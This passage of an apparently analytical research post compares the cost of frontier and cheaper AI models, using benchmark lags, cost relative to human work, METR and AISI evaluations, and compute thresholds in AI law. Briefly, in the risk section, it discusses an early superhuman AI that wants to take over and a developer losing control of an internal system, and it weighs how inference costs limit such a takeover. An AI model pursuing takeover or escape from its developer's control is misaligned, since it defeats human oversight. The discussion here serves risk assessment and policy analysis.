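An earlier pair of models shows that a small model can come close to a larger one on a few benchmarks but trail it by more on a broader set. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini, less than two weeks after GPT-5.4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Mistral AI release new hardware-efficient language models* (2026) reported that the mini came within 5% of the larger model's scores on one programming benchmark and one computer-use benchmark. On the ECI, which covers many more tests, GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 and the mini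 148.7. The 7-point difference is about half a year of progress at the frontier. The mini scored slightly below GPT-5, released seven months earlier, and the even smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 146.2, slightly below o3, released 11 months earlier.

In the same table, the full-size model gained 6.1 points between the GPT-5 generation in August 2025 and the GPT-5.4 generation in March 2026, while the mini gained 3.2 and the nano 5.3. The mini therefore improved at about 0.5 times the rate of the full-size model, and the nano at about 0.9 times. The divergence formula also predicts slower improvement in the small models, but this comparison is rough because the intervals are about 10 points wide and the price of the small models isn't held constant.

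### Does the cost burden persist?

Ord sees the recurring cost of reasoning as a lasting economic burden. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden fades. In its example, reproducing the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

Ord also analysed how the cost of running models on METR's tasks changed as time horizons grew, and Epoch AI objected to that sample too. It included only models that were state of the art when they came out, so the analysis couldn't show how cheaply later models did the same tasks.

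Ord and Epoch AI describe the costs facing different customers. In the worked example, the cost of a record score triples each year, while the cost of reaching any given score falls tenfold. A company that is satisfied with the year-0 record pays $10 a task at first, then $1, then 10 cents. A company that always wants the latest record pays $10, then $30, then $90. After two years the second company pays 900 times as much per task as the first. In general, the ratio after *t* years is (k × r)ᵗ.

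Even if records stopped getting more expensive, the second company would keep paying $10 a task indefinitely, because each time a score became cheap it would move to a new one. The burden therefore lasts as long as the frontier keeps moving and the company stays at it, though it fades for a company whose needs stay the same. Epoch AI agrees that the per-use cost can be significant in the short run, but a customer who always wants the best model keeps facing that cost. By mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI, so the models that Sol and Opus 5.5 had come close to had already been overtaken.

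Prices may also start to fall more slowly. Epoch AI suspects that a model below some number of parameters is too small to be a good general agent, even if it is trained to imitate a larger model (distillation). In that case, the price of a demanding job would eventually fall only as fast as the price of computing.

### Whether small models match the originals

All of these lags rest on the assumption that two models with the same score are equally useful. Tuning small models to benchmarks weakens that assumption, which is also a problem when measuring the price of a fixed score. Epoch AI describes heavily distilled models as more brittle, and warns in its consumer-hardware study that the real-world lag may be somewhat longer than measured. Open-weight models also tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, where developers can't tune their models to the questions.

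AISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, on narrow cyber tasks, but like Opus 4.5, from seven months earlier, on longer exercises that are closer to real work and require many steps in a simulated network. The 12-month lag on LM Arena, compared with 6 or 7 months on the other measures, also suggests that ordinary users notice differences that exam questions don't measure, although their votes partly reflect the style of an answer.

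R1 may be a more extreme case. It matched o1-preview on a benchmark within five months, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they also write that open models became capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth only in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half after R1.

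With progress at 15 ECI points a year, a cheap model whose score is overstated by 5 points has a true lag about four months longer than the measured one. A constant overstatement would lengthen every lag equally and leave the measured rate of progress among affordable models correct. That rate would be too high only if the overstatement were growing, for instance because developers were relying more on distillation each year. Repeating AISI's comparison of short and long tasks on successive cheap models would show whether the overstatement is growing.

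## How the cost of AI work compares with the cost of human work

A fixed limit such as $1 a task works well while the tasks stay the same, but it becomes a poor measure when models move on to longer tasks, which cost more whether a person or an AI does them. At $120 an hour, a person costs $120 for a one-hour programming job and $960 for an eight-hour one. A $10 limit on the AI's cost is about 8% of the human cost for the short job but only 1% for the long one.

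The alternative is to divide by what a person would cost:

cost share = cost of the AI doing a task / cost of a person doing the same task

In its July 2026 note on metrics, METR uses the inverse of the cost share, which it calls human-relative cost, so a cost share of 5% is a human-relative cost of 20. This measure still gives a useful number when AI is cheaper than people at every level of quality, while some other comparisons with people do not.

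On a fixed exam, dollars and cost share give the same trend. A GPQA question takes a person about as long to answer in 2026 as it did in 2024. So when Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holder rose 3- to 18-fold a year, its cost share rose by about as much. The choice matters for the time horizon, because there the tasks get longer as the models improve. Suppose the longest task that models can manage grows by a factor *H* each year, and the cost of doing it grows by a factor *C*. If wages don't change,

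yearly growth in cost share = C / H

If tasks get three times longer and cost AI three times as much, AI's cost as a share of the human cost stays the same. The dispute is over whether AI's cost has grown faster than task length.

### Ord's reading of METR's chart

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord defined a model's "hourly" cost as the cost of running it on a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person needs for that task. If a task takes a person two hours and the model's run costs $20, the hourly cost is $10, however quickly the model works. Dividing that rate by a person's hourly wage gives the cost share.

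Ord first asked METR what its test runs had cost. METR replied that the totals wouldn't help him, because it sometimes keeps a model running long after the model's success rate has levelled off. The total cost can be many times what was needed to reach that success rate.

A chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 plots time horizon against spending on logarithmic axes. The curve for people is nearly straight, since eight hours of work costs about eight times as much as one hour. The curves for AI models rise and then flatten.

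On such a chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and the lines for cheaper rates are further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that touches the model's curve. The model's hourly rate is lowest at the point of contact, which he calls the sweet spot. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon, and beyond it the horizon less than doubles. He also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

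| Worker | Cheapest hourly rate | Rates on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | About the same |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13 or less | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its final plateau begins |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | Not stated |

At $350 an hour, o3 would cost $525 for a task that a person does for $180, and it would fail half the time. For GPT-5, the readings give a cost of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, so a horizon 2.7 times as long cost 25 times as much. If METR had stopped spending at $10, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 would have been lower by about six months of progress, assuming horizons double every four months.

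But if heavy spending multiplied every model's horizon by 2.7, horizons would grow at the same rate without that spending. Spending can explain the growth only if newer models depend on it more than older ones did.

Ord found that the models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that the horizon trend comes partly from increases in spending that can't continue. If so, practical uses of AI agents would fall further behind the headline figures over time.

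Ord was more cautious by February 2026, when he described his result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in an online discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He still expected METR's horizons to keep rising partly through higher spending, since METR's test doesn't account for cost.

### What the chart can support

The weaker description seems right. The chart has few models, and Ord noticed that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from the costs of o1. He suspected that these models were several times cheaper than estimated, so their curves should be further left. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars supports his suspicion, because it has a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

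Some of the curves also jump at the end, which makes it hard to tell where they flatten. METR attributes the jumps to a reminder to submit an answer, which models receive when they are about to run out of tokens. A model could therefore have been making progress while its curve looked flat, because it had not yet submitted an answer.

A bigger weakness is that Ord plotted hourly cost against time horizon rather than release date. In order of release, his lowest hourly rates show no upward trend: $0.40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), $40 for o3 (April 2025), $0.40 for Grok 4 (July 2025) and at most $13 for GPT-5 (August 2025). The highest rates belong to OpenAI's models, which are also the ones with estimated prices, so the correlation between cost and time horizon may reflect a difference between companies more than a change over time.

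Another problem is that the horizontal axis shows a limit on spending per task, not the cost of a typical task. In METR's description of the token version, every run has the same budget, and a run that hasn't finished by a given point on the axis counts as a failure at that point. Suppose a model finishes most two-hour tasks for $2 each, but needs $10 for each of the few eight-hour tasks it can do. Raising the limit from $2 to $10 adds the eight-hour successes, which raise the fitted curve and so lengthen the 50% horizon, say from one hour to two. Ord's method then divides $10 by two hours and gets $5 an hour, although two-hour tasks cost this model $1 an hour.

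Ord's hourly rates can greatly overstate the cost of a model's ordinary work. In METR's published runs, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29, whereas Ord's readings imply $10 for a task of only 45 minutes. His rates are better understood as the price of pushing a model to its limit.

### Longer tasks and heavier spending

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that higher AI bills are not necessarily unsustainable. He expects a model to behave rather like a person at first, completing a task twice as long for twice the budget. Beyond some length, each further gain takes disproportionately more computing. A better model can extend the range over which cost grows in proportion to task length. Its longest tasks then cost more, but their cost as a share of the human cost doesn't rise, and developers could repeat the improvement without AI ever becoming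 more expensive than people. He would use the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from raising that share. A note in Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord credits Greenblatt with the same point.

Two hypothetical successors to one model illustrate the difference. Each of the three models succeeds on half the tasks at its time horizon, and human work costs $120 an hour.

| | Original | Successor A | Successor B |
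|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Human cost of a task that long | $120 | $480 | $480 |
| AI cost of a task that long | $6 | $24 | $240 |
| Cost share | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Horizon at a 5% cost share | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1 hour |

A and B would appear at the same point on METR's headline chart. A still does one-hour tasks for $6 and can do longer tasks at the same hourly rate. B is better than the original only if the customer spends ten times as much for each hour of human work.

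If developers repeat A's improvement, the next model has a 16-hour horizon and costs $96 for a job that a person would do for $1,920. If they repeat B's, the job costs $9,600, five times what the person charges. Progress like B's can continue for a while when the cost share starts low, but it soon becomes too expensive for ordinary work.

With a constant limit of $6 a task, A and B both have a one-hour horizon, the same as the original, so a chart drawn at that limit would show no progress in either case. That would be fair for B but badly wrong for A.

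Greenblatt's charts use made-up data, and he only suspects that his argument applies to real models. He thinks most progress in 2025 resembled A, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably in part by making good use of much more computing. The argument is also limited to tests whose tasks get longer, so it doesn't cover the rising cost of records on GPQA, where the questions stayed the same and all the extra spending was of B's kind.

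### What METR's data add

METR has not published yearly figures for the cost of AI work as a share of the cost of human work. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives no costs, and the token budget can differ between results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a late-2025 OpenAI model, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, though going beyond 5 million brought only a modest benefit. METR also warned against comparing token use between models, partly because the software around this model made it use more tokens per action.

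However, METR publishes the data from its individual runs, and anyone can multiply the token counts by market prices. One reanalysis took the tasks each model completed near its own 50% horizon and divided the model's cost by the human cost. The median ratio was about 3% for recent leading models and had not risen from one leading model to the next. Including failed attempts raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but produced no upward trend.

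The reanalysis also measured an affordable horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a given share of the human cost. From 2024 onwards, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was 1/4 of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or there was no limit. If most of the growth had come from models spending a larger share of the human cost, the tight limits should have slowed it considerably.

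These costs are rough estimates. METR's data give only one token total for each run, so the reanalysis had to assume that half the tokens were input and half were output. It also ignored discounts for cached text, so the true costs were probably lower. Selection could make the costs look too low, since the long tasks a model completed may be the ones that happened to suit it. The software around the models also varied. A steady bias would change the 3% figure but not the trend. To hide a large rise in cost share, the bias would have had to grow about as fast as the cost share did.

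On METR's tasks, then, the evidence favours Greenblatt. It also bears on the acceleration, because the affordable horizon doubles in about three months, whereas METR's headline horizon doubled every seven or eight months before 2024. There is no early growth rate at the same cost share to compare it with. But if the affordable horizon had grown as fast in 2023 as it did later, it would have risen about 13-fold that year, while the unlimited horizon rose threefold. The limit on cost share would then have had to reduce the horizon more than four times as much at the start of 2023 as at the end. That could have happened at the tightest limits if GPT-4 was expensive for the short tasks it could do, but it seems unlikely at a limit of a quarter of the human cost.

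A low cost share also leaves developers room to spend more. If AI does a task for 3% of what a person costs, its cost could rise about 33-fold before it matched the person's. If the cost share grew tenfold a year, that would take about 18 months.

### A direct comparison in dollars

METR (2026) measured spending and results for people and agents on one problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard, on fixed hardware, in as little time as possible. METR looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. At that budget, the cost share is 100%. The agent is better value below it, and the person is better value above it.

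To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind other records from their code. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1% of improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, which it called highly uncertain.

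METR ran six models for up to five days and $10,000 each, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, found no improvement that held up when METR remeasured their solutions. The other four had expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest.

The last column of this table uses the main estimate of human cost, $2,500 for each 1%. METR repeated the calculation with $1,000 and $10,000. All three results are points on the same agent's curve, so together they show how the cost share changes as Opus 4.8 spends more.

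| Spending by Opus 4.8 | Improvement | Human cost of the same improvement | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.12% | $300 | 40% |
| $3,300 | 1.32% | $3,300 | 100% |
| $14,400 | 1.44% | $3,600 | 400% |

The final row is above the $10,000 that METR describes as its limit for a run, so it may involve some extrapolation. Even so, by that point more than quadrupling the spending adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. GPT-5.5's results follow the same pattern.

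So any one model does have the diminishing returns Ord describes. But across models, the amount of work available at a 100% cost share rose from nothing to a few thousand dollars' worth in under a year, which is A's kind of progress.

One contest can't show how the costs compare for AI work in general, and this one was unusual. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of what most of the agents spent, so inference was a small part of their costs. METR attributes this to an inefficient setup that gave each agent continuous access to 32 processors, but doubts that a cheaper one would change the expenditure horizons much. The estimate of human costs excludes computing, on which the two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records.

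### The human side of the fraction

A cost share depends as much on the human cost as on the AI's. METR mostly times skilled contractors, who work from the same instructions as the agents and know nothing else about the project. METR warns that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert takes, because people doing equivalent work in their own jobs have much more context. Suppose a contractor needs two hours for a task that an employee who knows the code could do in 30 minutes. If both are paid the same hourly rate, an AI that costs 3% as much as the contractor costs 12% as much as the employee.

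The human cost of a task also isn't the same as its value. In the discussion with Ord, Ben West, a lead author of METR's original time horizon paper, pointed out that assuming a constant wage makes a task that takes twice as long worth exactly twice as much, which he found implausibly simple. A customer might be willing to pay a larger share of the human cost for long projects if few people can do them.

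### Paying for checking and repair

A 50% time horizon means that the agent fails half the time, and often somebody has to find out which half. Suppose a two-hour task costs $240 from a person. An AI attempts it for $7, or 3% of that, and a person then spends half an hour checking the result, for $60. If the attempt has failed, the person does the whole task from scratch. The average cost is

$7 + $60 + 0.5 × $240 = $187

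The finished work therefore costs 78% as much as hiring a person, not 3%. Making the AI free would lower that only to 75%, while raising the success rate to 80% would lower it to 48%. If checking takes an hour instead of half an hour, the average cost rises to $247, which is more than hiring the person from the start.

Repeated attempts only partly solve this, because they help only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

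Another way to get reliable work is to give the agent shorter tasks. In the discussion thread, Tremlett and Ord discuss a model that completes 70-minute tasks half the time for $100 each. If its chance of failing is the same in every minute of work, it should complete one-minute tasks 99% of the time, and Ord put the cost of each at about $1.43. The hourly rate doesn't change, but a person now has to divide the job into 70 pieces and put the results together. The estimate also depends heavily on how failures are assumed to occur. A different assumption changes the length of task that an agent can do with 99% reliability by a factor of 20.

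Work that passes an automatic test may still need repair. METR asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT contest to review the best agents' work. He would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected others as too brittle. If 60% of the improvement was usable at every budget, the $3,300 spent on Opus 4.8 to match a person bought about $2,000 worth of human work. Its cost share at that point would be 167% instead of 100%, excluding the cost of the maintainer's time.

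## Whether risk follows the best capability or the affordable one

A company that uses AI for routine work cares about its average result, because it pays for the failures too. Someone trying to cause harm may need only one success and may hardly care about the price. When assessing risk, there is therefore an argument for watching peak capability and another for watching affordable capability.

The argument for peak capability has three premises:

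1. Some harms need only one success.
2. Some actors can pay almost anything for that success.
3. AI developers have the strongest systems before anyone else does.

If all three hold, a high inference cost gives little protection, and a record score is a warning whatever it cost to set.

The argument for affordable capability has two premises:

1. Some harms grow with the number of users or attempts.
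2. Most actors have small budgets.

On this view, the danger comes when the price of a capability falls, which may be well after a model first demonstrates it. The arguments are compatible because they concern different harms, but some of the premises are weaker than they look.

### When one success is enough

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of someone seeking information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. That person wants very good answers to a few questions and can spend heavily on each. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that takes 10,000 times as much computing costs $100. Almost anyone could pay that once, but a million such answers would cost $100 million.

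One success among repeated attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that agents produce correct solutions but then fail to choose them, which limits what repeated attempts can achieve.

Failures also have to be harmless to the attacker. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker caught with probability *q*, and otherwise changes nothing. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

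p / (p + q)

With *p* at 1% and *q* at 4%, that is 20%. A bigger budget doesn't raise it. Most capability tests leave *q* out. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI says it can't tell from these tests whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

### Actors who can pay, and developers

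Governments and large companies can afford expensive inference, but they can also afford experts. AI adds to the danger from them only if it provides something their money couldn't already buy. That might be a result no expert can produce, much faster work, or secrecy, since a project with fewer staff has fewer people who might refuse to take part or reveal it. An AI that costs ten times as much as an engineer is poor value for a business but could still be useful to a government that can't recruit the engineer.

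The premise about developers has better support, because Anthropic's internal models were already ahead of its released ones. Developers can also run a new model on their own chips without paying list prices, so they may use it even when its cost deters customers. If the harm is a developer losing control of a system, or using it to gain power, the relevant capability is that of the best model inside the company.

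Even there, cost limits how much a company can run the model. Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for the 80,000 Hours podcast, found this reassuring, because an early superhuman AI that wanted to take over might not have enough computing power to run the copies it needed, and researchers could study it in the meantime. This limit protects only against plans that need many copies. It is also temporary, because a hundredfold gap in cost takes perhaps a year or two to close at the rates Roodman and others have measured.

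### Harms that grow with use

Fraud is the clearest case for the other argument, since the damage grows with the number of victims. But fraud is restrained by its cost relative to the gain more than by small budgets. A scam that earns $20 per success isn't worth running at a cost of $30 per success, however rich the gang is. At $3 it is worth running even for a poor gang, because the first successes pay for more attempts. A steady fall in cost can therefore cause a sudden rise in crimes committed for profit.

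Some capable attempts are already cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run on a short cybersecurity task with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Few criminals would find that a serious obstacle. For tasks like these, who can access the model and what safeguards it has probably matter more than money.

Open-weight models weaken both of those barriers, typically after some months' delay. They also lower the price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time. Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, about 45 times less. The comparison leaves out every task DeepSeek couldn't solve reliably, so it gives little evidence about the price of harder attacks. Defenders get the cheaper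 models too, and AISI regards the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

The table matches some harms to the capability that seems most relevant.

| Harm | Capability to watch | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | Peak | The user has to recognise a correct answer |
| Spying on one valuable target | Peak | Failed attempts may alert the target |
| A developer losing control of an internal system | Peak | Expensive inference limits the number of copies |
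| Fraud and mass break-ins for profit | Affordable | Activity depends on cost compared with gain |
| Flooding public debate with AI-written text | Affordable | Cheap models may already be good enough |

### What more money bought on the Erdős problems

Mathematics provides a harmless example of a task where one success is enough and a computer can recognise it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still unsettled in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing such problems, picked ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

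Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, stopping at $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the software around it. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
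|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each. The other three cost around $200,000 more, or about $67,000 each. The number of attempts and the software also varied, so these figures don't cleanly measure the effect of a larger budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the five solutions as a benchmark score.

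One of the three extra solutions came from the official run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at the lower rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts that seemed to reach the $300 limit had spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a solution that had cost $405. If they had set the limit at $500, the official score would have been three.

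The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the money. Nearly all the rest went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. Success was cheap for anyone who happened to choose the right problem, but someone who needed one particular problem solved would most likely have spent thousands of dollars and got nothing. The argument that risk follows the best capability is therefore stronger for an attacker who can choose among many targets than for one who has a single target.

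The cheapest success cost $47, so none of these attempts would have succeeded on a budget of $40. Astra can solve open Erdős problems, but saying so gives a misleading idea of what an ordinary subscriber can do with it.

Spending $220,000 didn't show the best AI capability either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. As the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* indicates, outsiders couldn't have bought the same results at any price. It is unclear how much of OpenAI's success came from a better model and how much from heavier spending.

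### AISI's cyber trend at a fixed token budget

AISI's main series on cyber capability limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. It uses a time horizon like METR's, but with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

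The trend steepened in this fixed-token series, which is evidence that the general indices lack. A higher token cap can't explain the change if AISI used the same cap in November, as its aim of comparing results over time suggests. The result doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

It still doesn't show that the 2024 acceleration holds at a fixed number of tokens. The second estimate updates the first to include newer models, so the two aren't rates for separate periods. The 4.7-month trend also starts with the first reasoning models, and there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

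The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a longer series, from Lyptus Research, with doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Because the longer period includes the recent years, doubling before 2024 must have taken longer than 9.8 months. The newest models in the series had a budget of two million tokens, far more than GPT-2, the oldest, could have used.

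Models with the same token cap can still use different numbers of tokens. If newer models work for longer before they stop, some of the growth in a capped series still comes from extra tokens. Better models probably explain much of the growth, though. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt without exceeding the cap.

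Runs with the same token cap can also differ widely in price. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's longer exercises cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A figure of $12,500 has circulated for Mythos Preview, but Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that it prices every token at the output rate of $125 per million. At the input rate of $25, the same number of tokens would cost $2,500, and caching would lower that further, so the true cost was probably far below $12,500.

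Most models could use up to 100 million tokens on that longer exercise, but AISI stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o at 10 million. Comparisons with those two older models are therefore fair only up to 10 million tokens.

### Choosing a budget for a safety test

A test with a low token limit can greatly understate what a model can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

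A 14-hour horizon involves extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours. A couple of months earlier, AISI had said that success rates without the small cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but the 60% could change substantially with longer tasks.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour of work and billions for a week. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. These long tasks are often the ones that matter most for safety.

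More tokens don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a higher limit still lets agents solve harder tasks.

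Evaluators can also look at the average cost per success, which AISI and the security company Irregular measured at different token limits on a set of difficult tasks. The cost is high at a very low limit because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the limit increases, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A test at a single low limit can therefore make an attack look less likely to succeed and more expensive than it is.

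The opposite mistake is to assume that most users have the capability shown in a very expensive run. A score at one budget can't show both what is possible and what most users can afford, so evaluators would do better to publish the curve of scores against budget and mark a few realistic budgets on it. Suggested amounts are $10 for a casual user, $10,000 for a criminal group and $1 million for a government. The highest budget matters for harms that need only one success, and the lowest for harms that grow as more people use the model.

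For open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw, better software around the model is a stronger reason to test with a generous budget than falling prices are. Most of the tenfold yearly fall in prices comes from new models, so users of an existing one won't gain a tenfold larger budget every year.

### Rules based on training compute

Several laws single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The laws use training compute as a rough proxy for capability, so that they apply only to the few models that might be dangerous.

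In a report published by the research organisation GovAI, Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this proxy. Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute, but the thresholds count only training compute, so a model below a threshold might perform as well as one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute as usual and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

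Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote a reply in August 2026 as a fellow at MIRI, though it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The stakes are higher for a ban than for the EU's rules. If Ord's example is realistic, people could use permitted models to do what the ban is supposed to prevent.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by training compute and tokens used. In every half-year period he examined, scores levelled off at high token counts, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, but his two token counts differ by a factor of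 only about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude.

On either figure, Ruiloba Portilla and Ord roughly agree about the exchange rate. In Ord's example, four factors of ten in inference replace three in training, or about 1.3 factors of inference for each factor of training. They disagree about how far the exchange can continue. Ruiloba Portilla has evidence for a gap of one factor of ten and thinks the returns run out well before three factors. Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau, but expects companies to keep pushing it further out.

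The evidence for an early plateau comes mostly from exams with short answers, where scores may flatten partly because the best models have few questions left to get right. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that the number of tokens models can use productively has generally grown over time, and he leaves out repeated attempts.

Results on long agent tasks look more favourable to Ord. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and every system was still improving at the top of the range. The paper measures progress in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because if one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, the best of the 11 is ten times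 as likely to come from the first side.

Extending a single run brought gains that rose to a peak and then declined. Once gains fall below 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the tokens are better spent on fresh attempts. So even when one long run plateaus, spending more may still improve results, as long as someone can pick out the best attempt. If nobody can, Ruiloba Portilla's plateau is probably the better guide to what more spending can achieve.

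The exchange rate and the plateau matter less for mass use than for a few important tasks. Paying 10,000 times the normal cost is feasible for a handful of questions but not for a whole customer base. Thresholds on training compute therefore still work fairly well against harms that depend on large-scale use. They work least well against harms that a single success can cause, where peak capability matters most.

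Ord doesn't propose abandoning thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute. One of his options is to add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference. That would cover more of the risk but make the rule harder to apply. Another is to regulate models by their measured capability, using tests that allow a lot of inference compute. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

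Inference can also make later models stronger without making them expensive to use. A developer can spend heavily on inference to get better answers, train a new model to produce similar answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it didn't, which is about the level of a professional player. Nobody knows whether the method works as well for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds this possibility harder to dismiss than the first, because cheaper inference makes the training examples cheaper to produce. Ord notes that the EU counts such inference as training compute, but its oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the European market.

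## Whether automation follows the best capability or the affordable one

Whether a company gains by automating a task depends on the full cost of the finished work, including checks and mistakes. AI does the task more cheaply than a person when

(c + v) / p + e × D < H

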